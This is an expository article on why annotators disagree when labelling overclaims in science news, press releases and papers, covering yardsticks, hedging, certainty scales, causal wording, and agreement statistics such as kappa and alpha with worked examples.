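# Annotator disagreement about what counts as an overclaim

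## What an overclaim judgment compares, and how agreement is measured

An overclaim is a statement that is more certain, causal, general or favourable than its backing allows. Science communication researchers ask people to mark overclaims in press releases, news stories and scientific papers. AI developers need the same kind of marks to test whether a language model reports evidence faithfully. Annotators often disagree, which is a problem because their marks are treated as the correct answers.

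Suppose that researchers follow 1,200 nurses in one city for four years. Nurses who nap on at least three afternoons a week score slightly higher on a memory test than nurses who do not. In their journal article the researchers write that napping "was associated with" higher scores. Three headlines follow:

- "Afternoon naps linked to better memory"
- "An afternoon nap may improve your memory, study suggests"
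- "Nurses who nap have better memories"

A careful reader could defend either marking or not marking each of these three headlines as an overclaim. One reader could accept "linked to" as everyday English for "associated with", while another could mark it because the headline leaves out the nurses and many people take "linked" to imply a cause. The headline with "may improve" has a causal verb and two hedges, words that weaken a speaker's commitment, and readers could disagree about whether the hedges make up for the verb. The headline about nurses names the right group and has no causal verb, but it presents a slight difference on one test in one city as a general fact about nurses.

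To decide whether the headline overclaims, the reader has to compare it with something, called the yardstick. A statement is an overclaim when it is stronger than its yardstick. Two people can disagree because they see the gap between the two differently, because they have different thresholds (how large the gap must be before they call it an overclaim), or because they use different yardsticks.

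Published definitions do not settle which standard a claim should be judged against. *Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?* (2026), a study of factual errors by language models, defines an overclaim as an overstatement of scope, exclusivity or certainty. It cites one earlier group that defined overclaims as statements that go beyond factual knowledge, and another that defined them as invalid claims that arise from subjective bias. The researchers found no dedicated measure of overclaiming, so they estimated only certainty, using the wording of the text and the model's internal confidence. A sentence such as "naps may help everyone's memory" could pass such a test and still be far too general.

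### Three yardsticks

The most concrete standard for comparison is a source text. Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014), in *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases*, compared 462 press releases from 20 British universities, and 668 news stories, with the journal articles behind them. They rated causal wording on a seven-step scale. The two lowest steps are "no statement" and "no relation", and the other five run from "drinking wine is associated with increased cancer rates" through "linked to", "might increase" and "can increase" to "increases". They counted a press release as exaggerated if its main claim ranked higher on the scale than the article's, and 33% did. On this scale "linked to" is one step above "associated with", so the first nap headline would count as a small step up.

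Sumner and colleagues used the article as a baseline without assuming that it was true. They point out that many articles already contain exaggeration, so their counts are probably too low. Comparing a retelling with its source detects only what someone added, so it misses errors already in the source.

An overclaim judgment also depends on how much of the source the annotator sees. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had fourteen language models answer 222 clinical questions from medical guidelines and attach a verbatim quote to each claim. A model judge (a language model that labels text in place of a human annotator) then saw only the question, the claim and its quotes. The quotes fully supported 37.1% of Claude Opus 5's claims. When the judge could also search the guideline sections that the model had read, the figure for the same claims rose to 85.1%.

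Of the 401 Claude Opus 5 claims that the short quotes did not fully support, 347 added a detail missing from the quote, such as the week of pregnancy in which to start aspirin. The other 54 inflated the quote by strengthening a recommendation, widening the group of patients or turning an association into a cause. A dataset that labels every unsupported claim an overclaim would count all 401.

Comparing a claim with the evidence is harder, because the annotator has to judge what the results can establish. In *RIGOURATE*, James, Xiao and colleagues (2026) compared claims in the abstract and introduction of individual machine-learning papers with the methods and results in the body, using a score from 0 to 1 instead of a true-or-false verdict. Eight language models gave the scores, first from the paper alone and then with a peer reviewer's comments as well. With the comments, 51.0% of scores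 rose and 32.6% fell, but the average shift was only 0.028.

An overclaim judgment also depends on what counts as evidence. *Defensive Writing in GPT Models* (2026) includes labelling instructions under which only results and facts count. A favourable judgment of the work does not support a claim just because it is repeated in another section of the same paper. Without such a rule, annotators would be checking the claim against the paper's own statements instead of its evidence, and a bold conclusion would justify an equally bold abstract.

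The remaining standard is the speaker's own belief. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) uses this standard to test the honesty of language models. The researchers put a model in a situation that gave it a reason to say something false, then asked it neutral questions about the same fact to find out what it consistently treated as true, and compared the answers. Whether the belief was correct did not affect the honesty score. The test covers yes-or-no and numerical facts and sets noncommittal answers aside, so it detects contradictions but not exaggerated confidence. Belief can still be used to judge confidence. A speaker who thinks a claim is 60% likely but introduces it with "certainly" has overclaimed relative to their belief, whatever the evidence is.

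A sentence can be an overclaim by one yardstick and not by another. In a variant of the nap study, the researchers' own abstract reads "napping improves memory in nurses", and a press officer who believes it copies the sentence word for word. The press release matches both its source and the officer's belief, but it overclaims relative to the evidence, because the researchers only observed who napped, and nurses on lighter shifts may both nap more and test better. If a colleague who privately thinks the study worthless writes that naps "may improve" nurses' memory, many annotators would accept that wording on the evidence, even though it is stronger than anything the colleague believes.

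### Falsehoods, lies and hype

An overclaim need not be false. If a randomized trial next year showed that naps do improve memory, the press officer's sentence would still have claimed more than its evidence supported when it appeared. Zhang and colleagues draw the same distinction in medicine, where a claim may be clinically correct even though its quote does not fully support it, or fully supported but wrong because the guideline is out of date. James and colleagues add that the claims they study are rarely outright false.

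A statement must meet more conditions to be a lie than to be an overclaim. Under the definition Ren and colleagues adopt, a lie is a statement that differs from what the speaker believes and that the speaker intends the listener to accept. Someone who states a false belief is inaccurate but may be honest. Most annotators of press releases and papers see only the text, so they cannot label lies.

Hype is closer to overclaiming, and people often use the words interchangeably. Intemann (2022), in *Understanding the Problem of "Hype"*, defines it as inappropriate exaggeration of the benefits of science, or of the evidence for those benefits. She distinguishes it from fraud because it requires neither a false statement nor an intention to mislead. One of her cases is a 2016 Washington Post story about stem cell treatment for stroke. The reporter mentioned that the trial had eighteen patients and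 tested only safety, but the headline was about "stunned" researchers and a patient whom the experiment had helped to walk, and the story focused on improvements that could not be attributed to the treatment in such a trial. Hype can therefore result from emphasis and omission, which an annotator who labels sentences one by one will miss. In another respect hype is narrower than overclaiming, because Intemann reserves the word for optimism and calls exaggerated risk "alarmism", while an overclaim can exaggerate either benefits or risks.

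Intemann's discussion of alarmism shows why two annotators could compare a claim with the same evidence, interpret that evidence the same way, and still disagree about whether the claim goes too far. In 1998 the biologist Patricia Hunt found that bisphenol A, a chemical then common in plastic baby bottles, damaged the eggs of mice. She later warned the public, and industry representatives accused her and others of alarmism. Whether the warning went too far depends on how much evidence one wants before speaking up about a possible danger to infants. Intemann argues that this is a value judgment about how bad it would be to be wrong.

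### Annotators, guidelines and gold labels

An annotator is a person who labels texts under written instructions, called guidelines. Many studies use the words rater, coder or reviewer instead. *Inter-annotator Agreement* (Artstein, 2017) explains why researchers measure agreement between annotators. When annotation begins there is no answer key, so nobody can check whether the labels are correct. Researchers can check whether different people, working separately from the same guidelines, assign the same labels. If they do not, the labels cannot all be correct.

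High agreement does not show that the annotators are right. Artstein and Poesio (2008), in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, observe that two witnesses may share a prejudice and both be wrong. Guidelines can even produce agreement on categories that make little sense. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, retell the story of a university team that sorted television shows by violence and worked hard to get its annotators to agree, but ended up with *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as a crime series. A rule that every causal verb counts as an overclaim would probably raise agreement on the nap headlines too, but it would also mislabel accurate reports of randomized trials as overclaims.

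Researchers usually write guidelines, try them on a sample and revise them until agreement looks high enough. One annotator then labels the rest alone. In the 2014 press-release study, two people coded 27% of the press releases and journal articles and 21% of the news stories, and one person coded each of the rest. The two coders gave the same answer 91% of the time.

When annotators disagree, most projects still want one label per item. The label that a dataset's makers treat as correct is the gold label, and settling a disagreement to reach it is called adjudication. Kraus and Kroll describe the common methods, which are taking a majority vote, bringing in a tie-breaker, or having the annotators discuss the item. Sumner, Schwartz and colleagues (2021), in *Disclosure of study funding and author conflicts of interest in press releases*, used two methods. For texts from 2011, they picked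 one of the two coders' answers at random. For texts from 2015, the coders discussed each discrepancy, and a third person ruled on the very few that remained. All these methods discard the rejected answers, which some researchers prefer to keep as part of a label distribution, the share of annotators who chose each label.

Researchers have to measure agreement before they adjudicate disagreements. Artstein and Poesio warn that labels from annotators who have consulted each other cannot show whether a new group would reproduce them.

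### Kappa and alpha

The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of items to which two annotators gave the same label. It is misleading when one label is rare. Artstein's example is a search for phrases that rename a gene, in a text where only about 200 of 19,000 words belonged to such phrases. Two annotators could mark entirely different sets of 200 words and still agree on about 98% of the text, because both left those words unmarked.

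Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Observed agreement is the share of items on which the two annotators agree. Expected agreement is the share they would reach if each kept their own overall rate of marking but placed the marks at random. The numerator is the agreement achieved beyond chance, and the denominator is the most agreement possible beyond chance. Perfect agreement gives 1, chance-level agreement gives 0, and agreement below chance gives a negative value.

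Suppose two annotators, A and B, read the same 100 summaries of studies and mark the ones that overclaim. In both of the invented cases below, they agree on 80 summaries, A alone marks 10, and B alone marks the other 10.

| | Overclaims common | Overclaims rare |
|---|---|---|
| Both mark | 20 | 2 |
| Only A marks | 10 | 10 |
| Only B marks | 10 | 10 |
| Neither marks | 60 | 78 |
| Raw agreement | 80% | 80% |
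| Expected agreement | 58% | 78.9% |
| Kappa | 0.52 | 0.05 |

Where overclaims are common, each annotator marks 30 of 100 summaries. By chance, both would mark 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of them and both would pass 0.7 × 0.7 = 49%, so they would agree on 58%. They actually agree on 80%, so kappa is (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) = 0.52. Where overclaims are rare, each annotator marks 12. Chance agreement is then 0.12 × 0.12 + 0.88 × 0.88 = 78.9%, so the same 80% observed agreement gives a kappa of only 0.05.

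A formula in Artstein and Poesio implies that, when both annotators mark at the same rate, kappa equals the share of A's marked summaries that B also marked, minus the share of A's unmarked summaries that B marked. In the common case that is 20 out of 30 minus 10 out of 70, or 67% minus 14%. In the rare case it is 2 out of 12 minus 10 out of 88, or 17% minus 11%, so B is only slightly more likely to mark a summary if A marked it.

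Krippendorff's alpha rests on the same idea but starts from disagreement. It is 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement. It can be used with any number of annotators, even if some of them skipped some items. It also lets researchers give different weights to different kinds of disagreement. If annotators place headlines on a scale of causal wording, a disagreement between "associated with" and "linked to" can count for much less than one between "no relation" and "increases", whereas plain kappa counts the two equally. A weighted version of kappa also allows different weights, for two annotators. Alpha estimates expected disagreement from all annotators' labels pooled together, with a small correction for sample size. For two annotators and unordered labels, alpha is usually very close to kappa. In the case with common overclaims, alpha is 0.526 and kappa is 0.524.

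Artstein and Poesio caution that different ways of weighting disagreements give different alphas for the same labels, and that often no weighting is obviously the natural one.

### Why kappas from different studies compare only roughly

The two invented cases differ only in their base rate, the share of items that carry a given label. The same effect appears in real data. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* (Kowalska, Holz and colleagues, 2026) describes two veterinary examiners who assessed dogs' left eyes to judge whether the dogs were fit for breeding. The examiners agreed on 53 of 60 dogs, or 88%, but nearly all the dogs passed, and kappa was 0.18. When Kowalska and colleagues rearranged the data so that passes and failures were about equal, but left the seven disagreements unchanged, kappa rose to 0.77.

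Researchers disagree about how to interpret low chance-corrected agreement when almost every label is "no". *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) treats the low score partly as an artefact, since it can be low even if judges match most of the time, and so reports raw agreement beside kappa and alpha. Artstein and Poesio think the low score is deserved, because annotators who cannot agree on the rare label have not shown that they can tell the labels apart, however often they agree on the common one. Their view seems better for overclaims, since the rare label is usually the one the study is about.

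Some researchers choose not to compute kappa. Sumner, Schwartz and colleagues left it out of their 2021 study of press releases because they considered it unreliable when raw agreement is as high as the 92% to 99% they found. They were coding whether a text mentioned funding and conflicts of interest, which is far more clear-cut than overclaiming. But the problem is more that mentions can be rare than that agreement is high. Coders agreed 92% of the time on whether a press release mentioned funding, and 29% of the press releases did. If both coders found mentions at about that rate, kappa would have been a respectable 0.81. Fewer than 2% of press releases and news stories mentioned conflicts of interest, however, so two coders who always answered "no" would have agreed almost perfectly. The 99% agreement on that question is therefore little evidence that coders could spot a mention.

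One remedy is to report agreement separately for each label. For left eyes in the veterinary study, agreement was 94% on passes and 22% on failures. The same calculation for the invented summaries gives 67% agreement on overclaims where they are common and 17% where they are rare, even though overall agreement is 80% in both cases.

Besides base rates, agreement depends on the number of labels and the mix of items. Two people who label at random with equal odds will agree half the time if they have two labels and a third of the time if they have three. Kappa corrects for that, but not for the fact that finer distinctions are harder to draw. On the mix of items, Artstein reports a study in which four annotators rated how well a computer character's replies fitted the conversation. Alpha was 0.786 overall and 0.794 for direct answers, but for evasive replies, about half the data, it was 0.097,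 barely above chance. The annotators could tell the two kinds of reply apart, which was enough to keep the overall score high. A collection that mixes blatant exaggerations with scrupulous summaries could look reliable for the same reason, even if its annotators were guessing on everything in between.

The published agreement figures for overclaims and related judgments are not directly comparable. The 2014 press-release study has a kappa of 0.88, but that is a mean across its coding and does not show how well coders agreed on causal wording. Zhang and colleagues report 0.853 for two people who sorted 70 claims by how far the quotes supported them. Both people co-wrote the paper, and Artstein and Poesio warn that close collaborators may agree because they know what the research is for, not because the guidelines are clear. *RIGOURATE* reports an alpha of 0.62 on a five-point scale, but this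 measures agreement between human ratings and language models' scores, not between people.

There is also no settled standard for a good score. A scale that is popular in medicine labels scores from 0.4 to 0.6 "moderate" and scores from 0.6 to 0.8 "substantial". Krippendorff once allowed tentative conclusions from 0.67 upwards and later described even 0.8 as "a pretty low standard". The annotators' score of 0.52 on the invented summaries is moderate on the first scale but below the minimum Krippendorff set for tentative conclusions.

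## Certainty and hedging

A statement can overclaim by sounding more certain than its evidence justifies. Researchers who study this usually ask annotators about the wording of one sentence at a time and compare it with the source later. They rarely ask whether a text overclaims. Some ask which words are hedges, others what each hedge applies to, and others how certain the whole sentence sounds.

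In an invented sentence about the nurses, "Naps may improve memory and reduce errors," nearly every reader will identify "may" as a hedge. It is less obvious whether "may" also weakens the claim about errors, and readers who agree on that could still disagree about how certain the sentence is. Across studies, annotators tend to agree most on identifying hedges, less on which claims the hedges weaken, and least on the degree of certainty, although the studies measure agreement so differently that only large gaps mean much.

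### Spotting hedges

Many of the early collections of annotated hedges come from biomedicine, because software that extracts facts from papers, such as which protein acts on which, has to separate findings from guesses. For *The Language of Bioscience* (2004), Light, Qiu and Srinivasan had four people label sentences from biomedical abstracts as definite, slightly speculative or highly speculative. Two of them read the same 63 abstracts on gene regulation. One marked 76 sentences as speculative to some degree and the other marked 67, with 52 sentences in common. Their kappa for speculative versus definite was 0.68. Another pair, who read the last two sentences of 100 abstracts on Crohn's disease, had a kappa of 0.63.

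The annotators had no list of hedge words and had to judge whether a statement went beyond the results. This is harder than looking for "may" but more accurate, because "may" sometimes reports a fact about variation, as in a sentence saying that a protein's activity in tumours "may either be lower or higher" than in healthy tissue. Light and colleagues also tried a simple program that flagged any sentence containing one of fourteen strings, such as "suggest", "likely" and "may". On abstracts not used to draw up the list, it caught 79% of the speculative sentences, but only 55% of the sentences it flagged were speculative.

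*Weakly Supervised Learning for Hedge Classification in Scientific Literature* (Medlock and Briscoe, 2007) added rules for borderline cases. Under its guidelines, "remains to be elucidated" is a hedge because the writer admits not knowing something. The word "can" is not a hedge when it means that something happens in some cases. One of the researchers and a genetics expert then labelled 1,537 sentences from papers on fruit flies, and the agreement between their labels had an F1 score of 0.83.

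F1 is a common measure of agreement on rare labels. For two annotators, it is twice the number of items that both marked, divided by the total number of marks they made. This is the same calculation as the per-label agreement in the previous section, which was 67% for the invented summaries where overclaims were common. F1 does not correct for chance, but it ignores items that neither annotator marked, so a large number of unhedged sentences cannot inflate it. The gene-regulation pair's F1 is 0.73.

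Medlock and Briscoe reviewed the disagreements and concluded that most were obvious hedges that one annotator had overlooked. Correcting those raised F1 to 0.97. They acknowledge that the corrected figure no longer measures independent agreement, and it is easy to call something an oversight after seeing the other annotator's answer. Their explanation is still plausible, because hedges are small words and people who read hundreds of sentences will miss some.

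Vincze, Szarvas and colleagues (2008), in *The BioScope corpus*, had two linguistics students mark the exact hedge words in more than 20,000 sentences. The students' F1 was 0.84 on radiology reports, 0.79 on abstracts and 0.78 on full papers. Part of the difference comes from words that are hedges in one kind of text but not in another. In radiology reports, "or" usually separates two possible diagnoses and is labeled a hedge 98% of the time, compared with 9% in the abstracts.

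Farkas, Vincze and colleagues (2010), in *The CoNLL-2010 Shared Task*, describe a competition for hedge-detection software that used BioScope's scientific texts, newly annotated papers and paragraphs from Wikipedia. Two linguists annotated the texts and a chief annotator settled their differences. The organisers report how well the software reproduced the final labels, but not how often the linguists agreed. The best F1 was 0.86 for finding uncertain sentences in biology papers and 0.60 for Wikipedia. Without an agreement figure, readers cannot tell whether the Wikipedia score is low because the task was hard for the software of the time or because the annotators were inconsistent.

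The word "uncertain" also meant different things in the two halves of the competition. In the Wikipedia half, it was closer to "unsupported" than to "tentative". Annotators looked for "weasel words", vague expressions that offer an opinion without a source, such as "some people claim", and any sentence containing one counted as uncertain. The list of typical weasels includes "probably" and "perhaps", but also "clearly", "obviously" and "legendary". "Naps clearly improve memory" could therefore have the same label as "Naps perhaps improve memory", although the first is much more likely to be an overclaim.

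### Marking what a hedge applies to

A sentence often contains several claims, and a hedge may weaken only some of them. The BioScope annotators therefore also marked each hedge's scope, the text it applies to. Their guidelines required them to mark the shortest possible hedge and the longest scope the grammar allowed. The scope of a verb such as "suggest" or "may" normally runs to the end of its clause, so in the invented sentence "may" would cover both the memory and the errors.

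Sometimes annotators can't tell how much of a sentence is uncertain. One radiology report reads "Mild viral or reactive airways disease is detected." "Mild" may describe the disease whatever its cause, or only if it is viral. Vincze and colleagues say that context rarely resolves such cases, so they told annotators to mark the wider scope. A rule like this helps annotators agree even when they don't know what the radiologist meant.

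Even with these rules, the students' F1 for exact scopes was 0.82 on radiology reports, 0.77 on abstracts and 0.63 on full papers, where sentences are longer and more complicated. These figures appear to cover only hedges that both students had marked, since agreement on where a scope begins is sometimes higher than agreement on the hedges themselves. If so, the students would have agreed on both the hedge and its exact scope only about half the time in full papers (0.78 for hedges × 0.63 for scopes = 0.49).

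Different guidelines can change the labels far more than different annotators can. The Genia Event corpus covers many of the same abstracts as BioScope. Its annotators identified biological events, such as one protein activating another, and labelled each as certain, probable or doubtful. Vincze, Szarvas and colleagues (2011), in *Linguistic scope-based and biological event-based speculation and negation annotations*, compared the two collections on 958 shared abstracts. They counted an event as a match if it was labelled probable in Genia and was at least partly within the scope of a hedge in BioScope. They found 1,295 matches and 3,941 mismatches.

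In one example, researchers write that their data "suggest" that changes in a protein complex are a key mechanism for increasing a gene's activity. The sentence contains six events by Genia's count. Genia's annotators judged each event separately and labelled two of them probable, because the others, such as the changes themselves, were not in doubt. BioScope's annotators put all six within the scope of "suggest", because the scope runs to the end of the clause. If a press officer copied the sentence but deleted "suggest", it would overstate two claims by Genia's labels and six by BioScope's.

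Vincze and colleagues examined a sample of 200 mismatches between the BioScope and Genia annotations, half of them about negation. Where only BioScope had marked an event, 68% of the mismatches involved events nested inside other events, and 5% were annotation errors. Where only Genia had marked it, 72% came from different views of what a word means, and 11% were errors. For instance, Genia's annotators treated a molecule's "ability" to cause something as probable, while BioScope's did not regard "ability" as a hedge. Very little of the disagreement came from carelessness, because the two teams had set out to annotate different things.

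### Rating how certain a sentence sounds

Checking whether a news story expresses more certainty than the paper behind it requires degrees of certainty as well as a list of hedges. The gene-regulation annotators could tell speculative sentences from definite ones, but they could not agree on how speculative a sentence was. Of the 52 sentences that both called speculative, one annotator rated 16 as highly speculative. The other gave that rating to 5 of those 16 (31%) and to 10 of the remaining 36 (28%). One annotator's rating therefore barely helped predict the other's, and kappa was 0.03. The sample is too small for a precise figure, but Light and colleagues thought agreement was poor enough to propose dropping the distinction between highly speculative and other speculative sentences.

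In 2007 Victoria Rubin had annotators rate the certainty of statements in news articles on five levels, and their agreement (kappa) was 0.41. Pei and Jurgens (2021), in *Measuring Sentence-Level and Aspect-Level (Un)certainty in Science Communications*, could find no closer comparison for their own study, in which annotators rated the certainty of scientific findings from news stories and abstracts on a six-point scale. They did much more than most researchers to get annotators to agree. They recruited people at a US university who had extensive experience of reading research, trained them for an hour and kept only those whose labels closely matched a gold standard. Those annotators then did four rounds of practice and discussion, two on whole sentences and two on separate aspects of certainty. On the first 1,000 findings, their agreement (alpha) on whole sentences was 0.67.

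The rise from 0.41 to 0.67 probably overstates what the training achieved. If Rubin's kappa was the plain version, it treated near misses on the scale as full disagreements, whereas alpha can count them as partial agreement. Pei and Jurgens say that the two statistics are only roughly comparable. They also chose their 1,000 findings so that half contained at least one hedge. In an ordinary sample, most sentences sound certain (in one earlier collection, 87% were labeled "very certain"), so the problem with rare labels returns. The alpha of 0.67, reached after selection, training and four rounds of practice, is about the level at which Krippendorff would once have allowed tentative conclusions.

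The same annotators also judged six aspects of certainty separately, deciding whether each was present and, if so, whether the wording was certain. A writer can be unsure about a number ("approximately 250 people"), the extent of something ("mainly"), its probability ("possibly"), the conditions under which it holds, or what people should do about it. The sixth aspect, framing, is how committed the writer is to the claim, as in "we suspect" versus "we conclude". Average alpha was 0.57. Dividing certainty into aspects did not improve agreement, perhaps because annotators also had to decide which aspect a phrase belonged to.

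The aspects help explain why counting hedges is a poor substitute for asking people. Doubt about probability, or about what to do next, was associated with much lower certainty ratings for the whole sentence, while doubt about a number or an extent made little difference. A hedge count gives "roughly 40% of nurses" and "possibly caused by naps" the same score. Across the annotated findings, the correlation between the number of hedges and rated certainty had a magnitude of 0.55, so the number of hedges explains about 30% of the variation in ratings.

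Three of the findings show how far the two can come apart:

| Hedge words counted | Finding | Rated certainty |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | A proposal to use the "apparent receding contact angle" to describe surfaces that repel liquids | 4.0 |
| 1 | Disrupted body clocks, as in jet lag, "might be linked" to a higher risk of cancer | 1.0 |
| 0 | A statement that "further research is necessary" to find out whether a link is causal | 1.5 |

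The program counted "apparent" as a hedge twice in the finding about surfaces, but an apparent contact angle is a technical measurement, and the word doesn't express doubt there. The sentence that calls for further research contains no word from the hedge list, yet it expresses strong doubt that one thing causes the other. It would probably count as a hedge under Medlock and Briscoe's guidelines because it is an admission of ignorance. If a journalist cut only that sentence, the story would become more certain, but its hedge count would stay the same.

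### Four distortions, labelled separately

The studies so far come from different teams using different texts, so they cannot show whether certainty is harder to judge than other qualities of a claim. *Understanding Fine-grained Distortions in Reports of Scientific Findings* (Wührl, Wright and colleagues, 2024) covers four qualities in one dataset: causality, certainty, generality and sensationalism. The dataset contains 800 pairs of findings, each matching a finding from a paper in medicine, biology, psychology or computer science with a news story's or tweet's version of it. The researchers chose pairs that an earlier project had scored as close in content and left out those that were almost word for word the same. Most of the remaining differences were subtle, which makes disagreement more likely than in a collection with many blatant exaggerations.

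The annotators were crowdworkers with at least an undergraduate degree in the field or a closely related one. In pilot studies, Wührl and colleagues had asked people to label all four qualities of a finding at once, and agreement was very low. They suspected that switching between concepts was too demanding, so they made each quality a separate task with its own format. Each annotator spent about 13 minutes on ten or twelve items. Three people labelled each item for causality, certainty and generality. For sensationalism, two people judged each set of four findings.

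| Quality | What annotators did | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Causality | Chose between causation, correlation, no relation mentioned, and an explicit statement that there is no relation | Kappa 0.21, F1 0.38 |
| Certainty | Rated one finding on a four-point scale | Kappa 0.20, F1 0.35, rank correlation 0.44 |
| Generality | Decided which finding in a pair was more general, or that they were equal | Kappa 0.20, F1 0.42 |
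| Sensationalism | Picked the most and least sensational of four findings | Split-half correlation 0.44 |

The rank correlation measures whether two annotators put findings in a similar order, even if one of them gives higher ratings throughout. For sensationalism, Wührl and colleagues divided the annotations into two halves, computed a score for each finding from each half and correlated the scores. A value of 1 would mean perfect consistency on either measure, but the sensationalism scores combine several choices, so the figure does not show that annotators agreed more on sensationalism than on causality.

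Kappas of about 0.2 are very low, and agreement was low in every field. For certainty, kappa ranged from 0.15 in computer science to 0.22 in biology and psychology. A degree in the subject and a simpler task were evidently not enough to produce high agreement. Wührl and colleagues attribute the low agreement to the difficulty of the tasks and to a subjective element in some of them, and argue that two annotators can give different labels without either being wrong.

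The certainty instructions may have added to the problem. The examples label "Sunscreen might prevent skin cancer" as uncertain, the same sentence with "could" as somewhat uncertain, and with "can" as somewhat certain. But "Overconsumption of sugar can cause diabetes" is labeled somewhat uncertain, so an annotator who saw "can" in a new sentence had a precedent for either label. In the other projects, Farkas and colleagues list "can" among typical hedges, while Medlock and Briscoe exclude it when it describes something that researchers have observed.

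Wührl and colleagues combined the three labels for each item using a statistical model that gives more weight to annotators who seem more reliable. The combined labels showed a change in certainty between the paper and the news story or tweet for 60% of findings. Such a change can come from the annotators as well as from the journalist, because different people may have rated the two sentences, and two people often gave different ratings to the same sentence. Combining labels reduces this noise but doesn't remove it.

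The direction of the changes is more informative than their number, because random differences in labelling should produce about as many rises as falls. Certainty rose in about 33% of pairs and fell in about 27%, a difference of only about six percentage points. Most changes were between neighbouring levels. When Wührl and colleagues merged the intermediate levels, 15% of the findings that papers presented as certain were reported as uncertain, and 13% of the uncertain findings were reported as certain.

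Pei and Jurgens found a slight difference in the opposite direction. They trained a language model on their annotators' ratings and used it to compare 6,586 findings in abstracts with matching sentences in the news. The news versions were less certain by about 0.03 points on the six-point scale. For example, one abstract stated that being bullied "increases" the risk of sleep disorders, and the news version had "may increase". The studies differ in their texts and methods, so each result could be right for its own sample. Neither is good evidence that journalists routinely make findings sound much more certain than scientists do.

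The gap in agreement between the two studies is much larger. Some of it must come from the choice of statistic and from Wührl and colleagues' subtler material. But even their rank correlation, which accounts for the order of the levels, is a modest 0.44. Pei and Jurgens selected their annotators and gave them practice, which probably explains part of the rest, but neither study tested training on its own.

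### "Likely" as a number

In all these tasks, annotators judge how certain a sentence sounds but don't report what probability they think it expresses. Two annotators could both rate "Naps are likely to improve memory" as somewhat certain even if the first takes it to mean a 60% probability and the second 85%. If the evidence supported 70%, the second would consider the sentence an overclaim and the first an understatement.

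In the best-known example, the CIA analyst Sherman Kent recalled in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that a 1951 report had called a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia "a serious possibility". Kent had meant about a 65% chance. When he asked the colleagues who had approved that wording with him what chance they had in mind, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%, so they disagreed even about whether an attack was more likely than not.

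Publishing definitions of probability words does not ensure that readers follow them. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate research for governments, defines "very likely" as a probability above 90%. In a 2009 experiment, Budescu, Broomell and Por asked volunteers to put numbers on such words in sentences from the panel's reports. The volunteers' numbers differed from the definitions even when they could see the definitions, and the differences were related to their views on climate change. Printing the numerical range next to the word brought readers closer to the intended meaning. An annotator who doubts a claim may therefore also interpret its probability words differently, which would make disagreement about the evidence look like disagreement about language.

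Language models assign many of these words probabilities similar to those people assign. Belém, Kelly and colleagues, in *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans* (2024), asked ten models what probability a speaker had in mind when calling a statement "likely", "possible" and so on. Seven gave answers broadly similar to people's. But the models' answers depended more than people's did on whether the statement was true, even though the question was about the speaker's belief. In the same year, Tang, Shen and Kejriwal compared estimates from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with earlier human estimates. The models matched people on some English probability words but not on others, and they also diverged when the context was Chinese. Newer models may behave differently, but anyone designing a calibration test that turns "likely" into a single number still has to choose whose interpretation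 to use.

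## Causal strength

A statement can also overclaim by presenting a correlation as causal, as "napping improves memory" does in the invented study of nurses. "Napping may improve memory" is less certain, but it is still a causal claim.

Researchers have probably studied causal overclaims more than any other kind. Yu, Li and Wang (2019), in *Detecting Causal Language Use in Science Findings*, call them a major type of misinformation in science communication. Such overclaims can affect medical treatment, as when doctors recommended hormone replacement therapy to postmenopausal women based on observational studies, in which researchers record what people do without assigning them to a treatment. Annotators can agree almost perfectly on causal wording in one study and only slightly more often than chance in another, even though causal overclaims look easy to measure. A verb such as "improves"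 is easy to find, and the design of a study limits what its results can show.

### The ladder of causal wording

Most of this research builds on the seven-step scale that Sumner and colleagues used in 2014 to compare press releases with journal articles. They graded the headline and first two sentences of each press release and news story, and the abstract and discussion of each journal article. If a text made claims of different strengths, they used the strongest. When a press release exaggerated a causal claim, 81% of the resulting news stories did too, compared with 18% when the press release did not.

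*The association between exaggeration in health-related science news and academic press releases* (Bratton, Adams and colleagues, 2019) repeated the study with press releases from 2014 and 2015. This time two people coded every text. Exaggerated causal claims appeared in 27% of press releases, compared with 33% in the original study, a difference that could be due to chance. The figures for news stories were 82% and 16%, almost the same as before.

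The scale puts wordings in a logical order, but readers may not notice every step. Bratton and colleagues report that, in later experiments on headlines, the same research group found that readers did not consistently distinguish "associated with", "linked to" and "might increase". When the group stopped counting moves among these three as exaggeration, the rate for the original press releases fell from 33% to 19%. The share of press releases that overclaim therefore depends on the number of steps in the scale, but news stories tended to exaggerate when press releases did under either count.

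Researchers in natural language processing (NLP) have simplified the scale in other ways. In *Measuring Correlation-to-Causation Exaggeration in Press Releases*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2020) sorted sentences into correlational, conditional causal, direct causal and "not claim". Two annotators labelled the same 200 sentences and reached a kappa of 0.95. The team had excluded sentences that mixed several types, but these made up only 24 of 2,100, too few to explain such high agreement.

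Yu and colleagues then trained a model on the labels and applied it to press releases about 6,244 observational studies with purely correlational conclusions. They counted a press release as exaggerated only if it made a direct causal claim, and 22% did.

| Wording | Original scale | After merging steps that readers confuse | Yu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| "associated with" | Correlational | Merged step | Correlational |
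| "linked to" | Ambiguous | Merged step | Correlational |
| "might increase" | Conditional causal | Merged step | Conditional causal |
| "can increase" | Can cause | Can cause | Direct causal |
| "increases" | Unconditionally causal | Unconditionally causal | Direct causal |
| Exaggerated press releases | 33% | 19% | 22%, in a different sample |

If a press officer changes "napping was associated with better memory" to "napping may improve memory", that is a two-step exaggeration on the original scale but no exaggeration under the other two methods.

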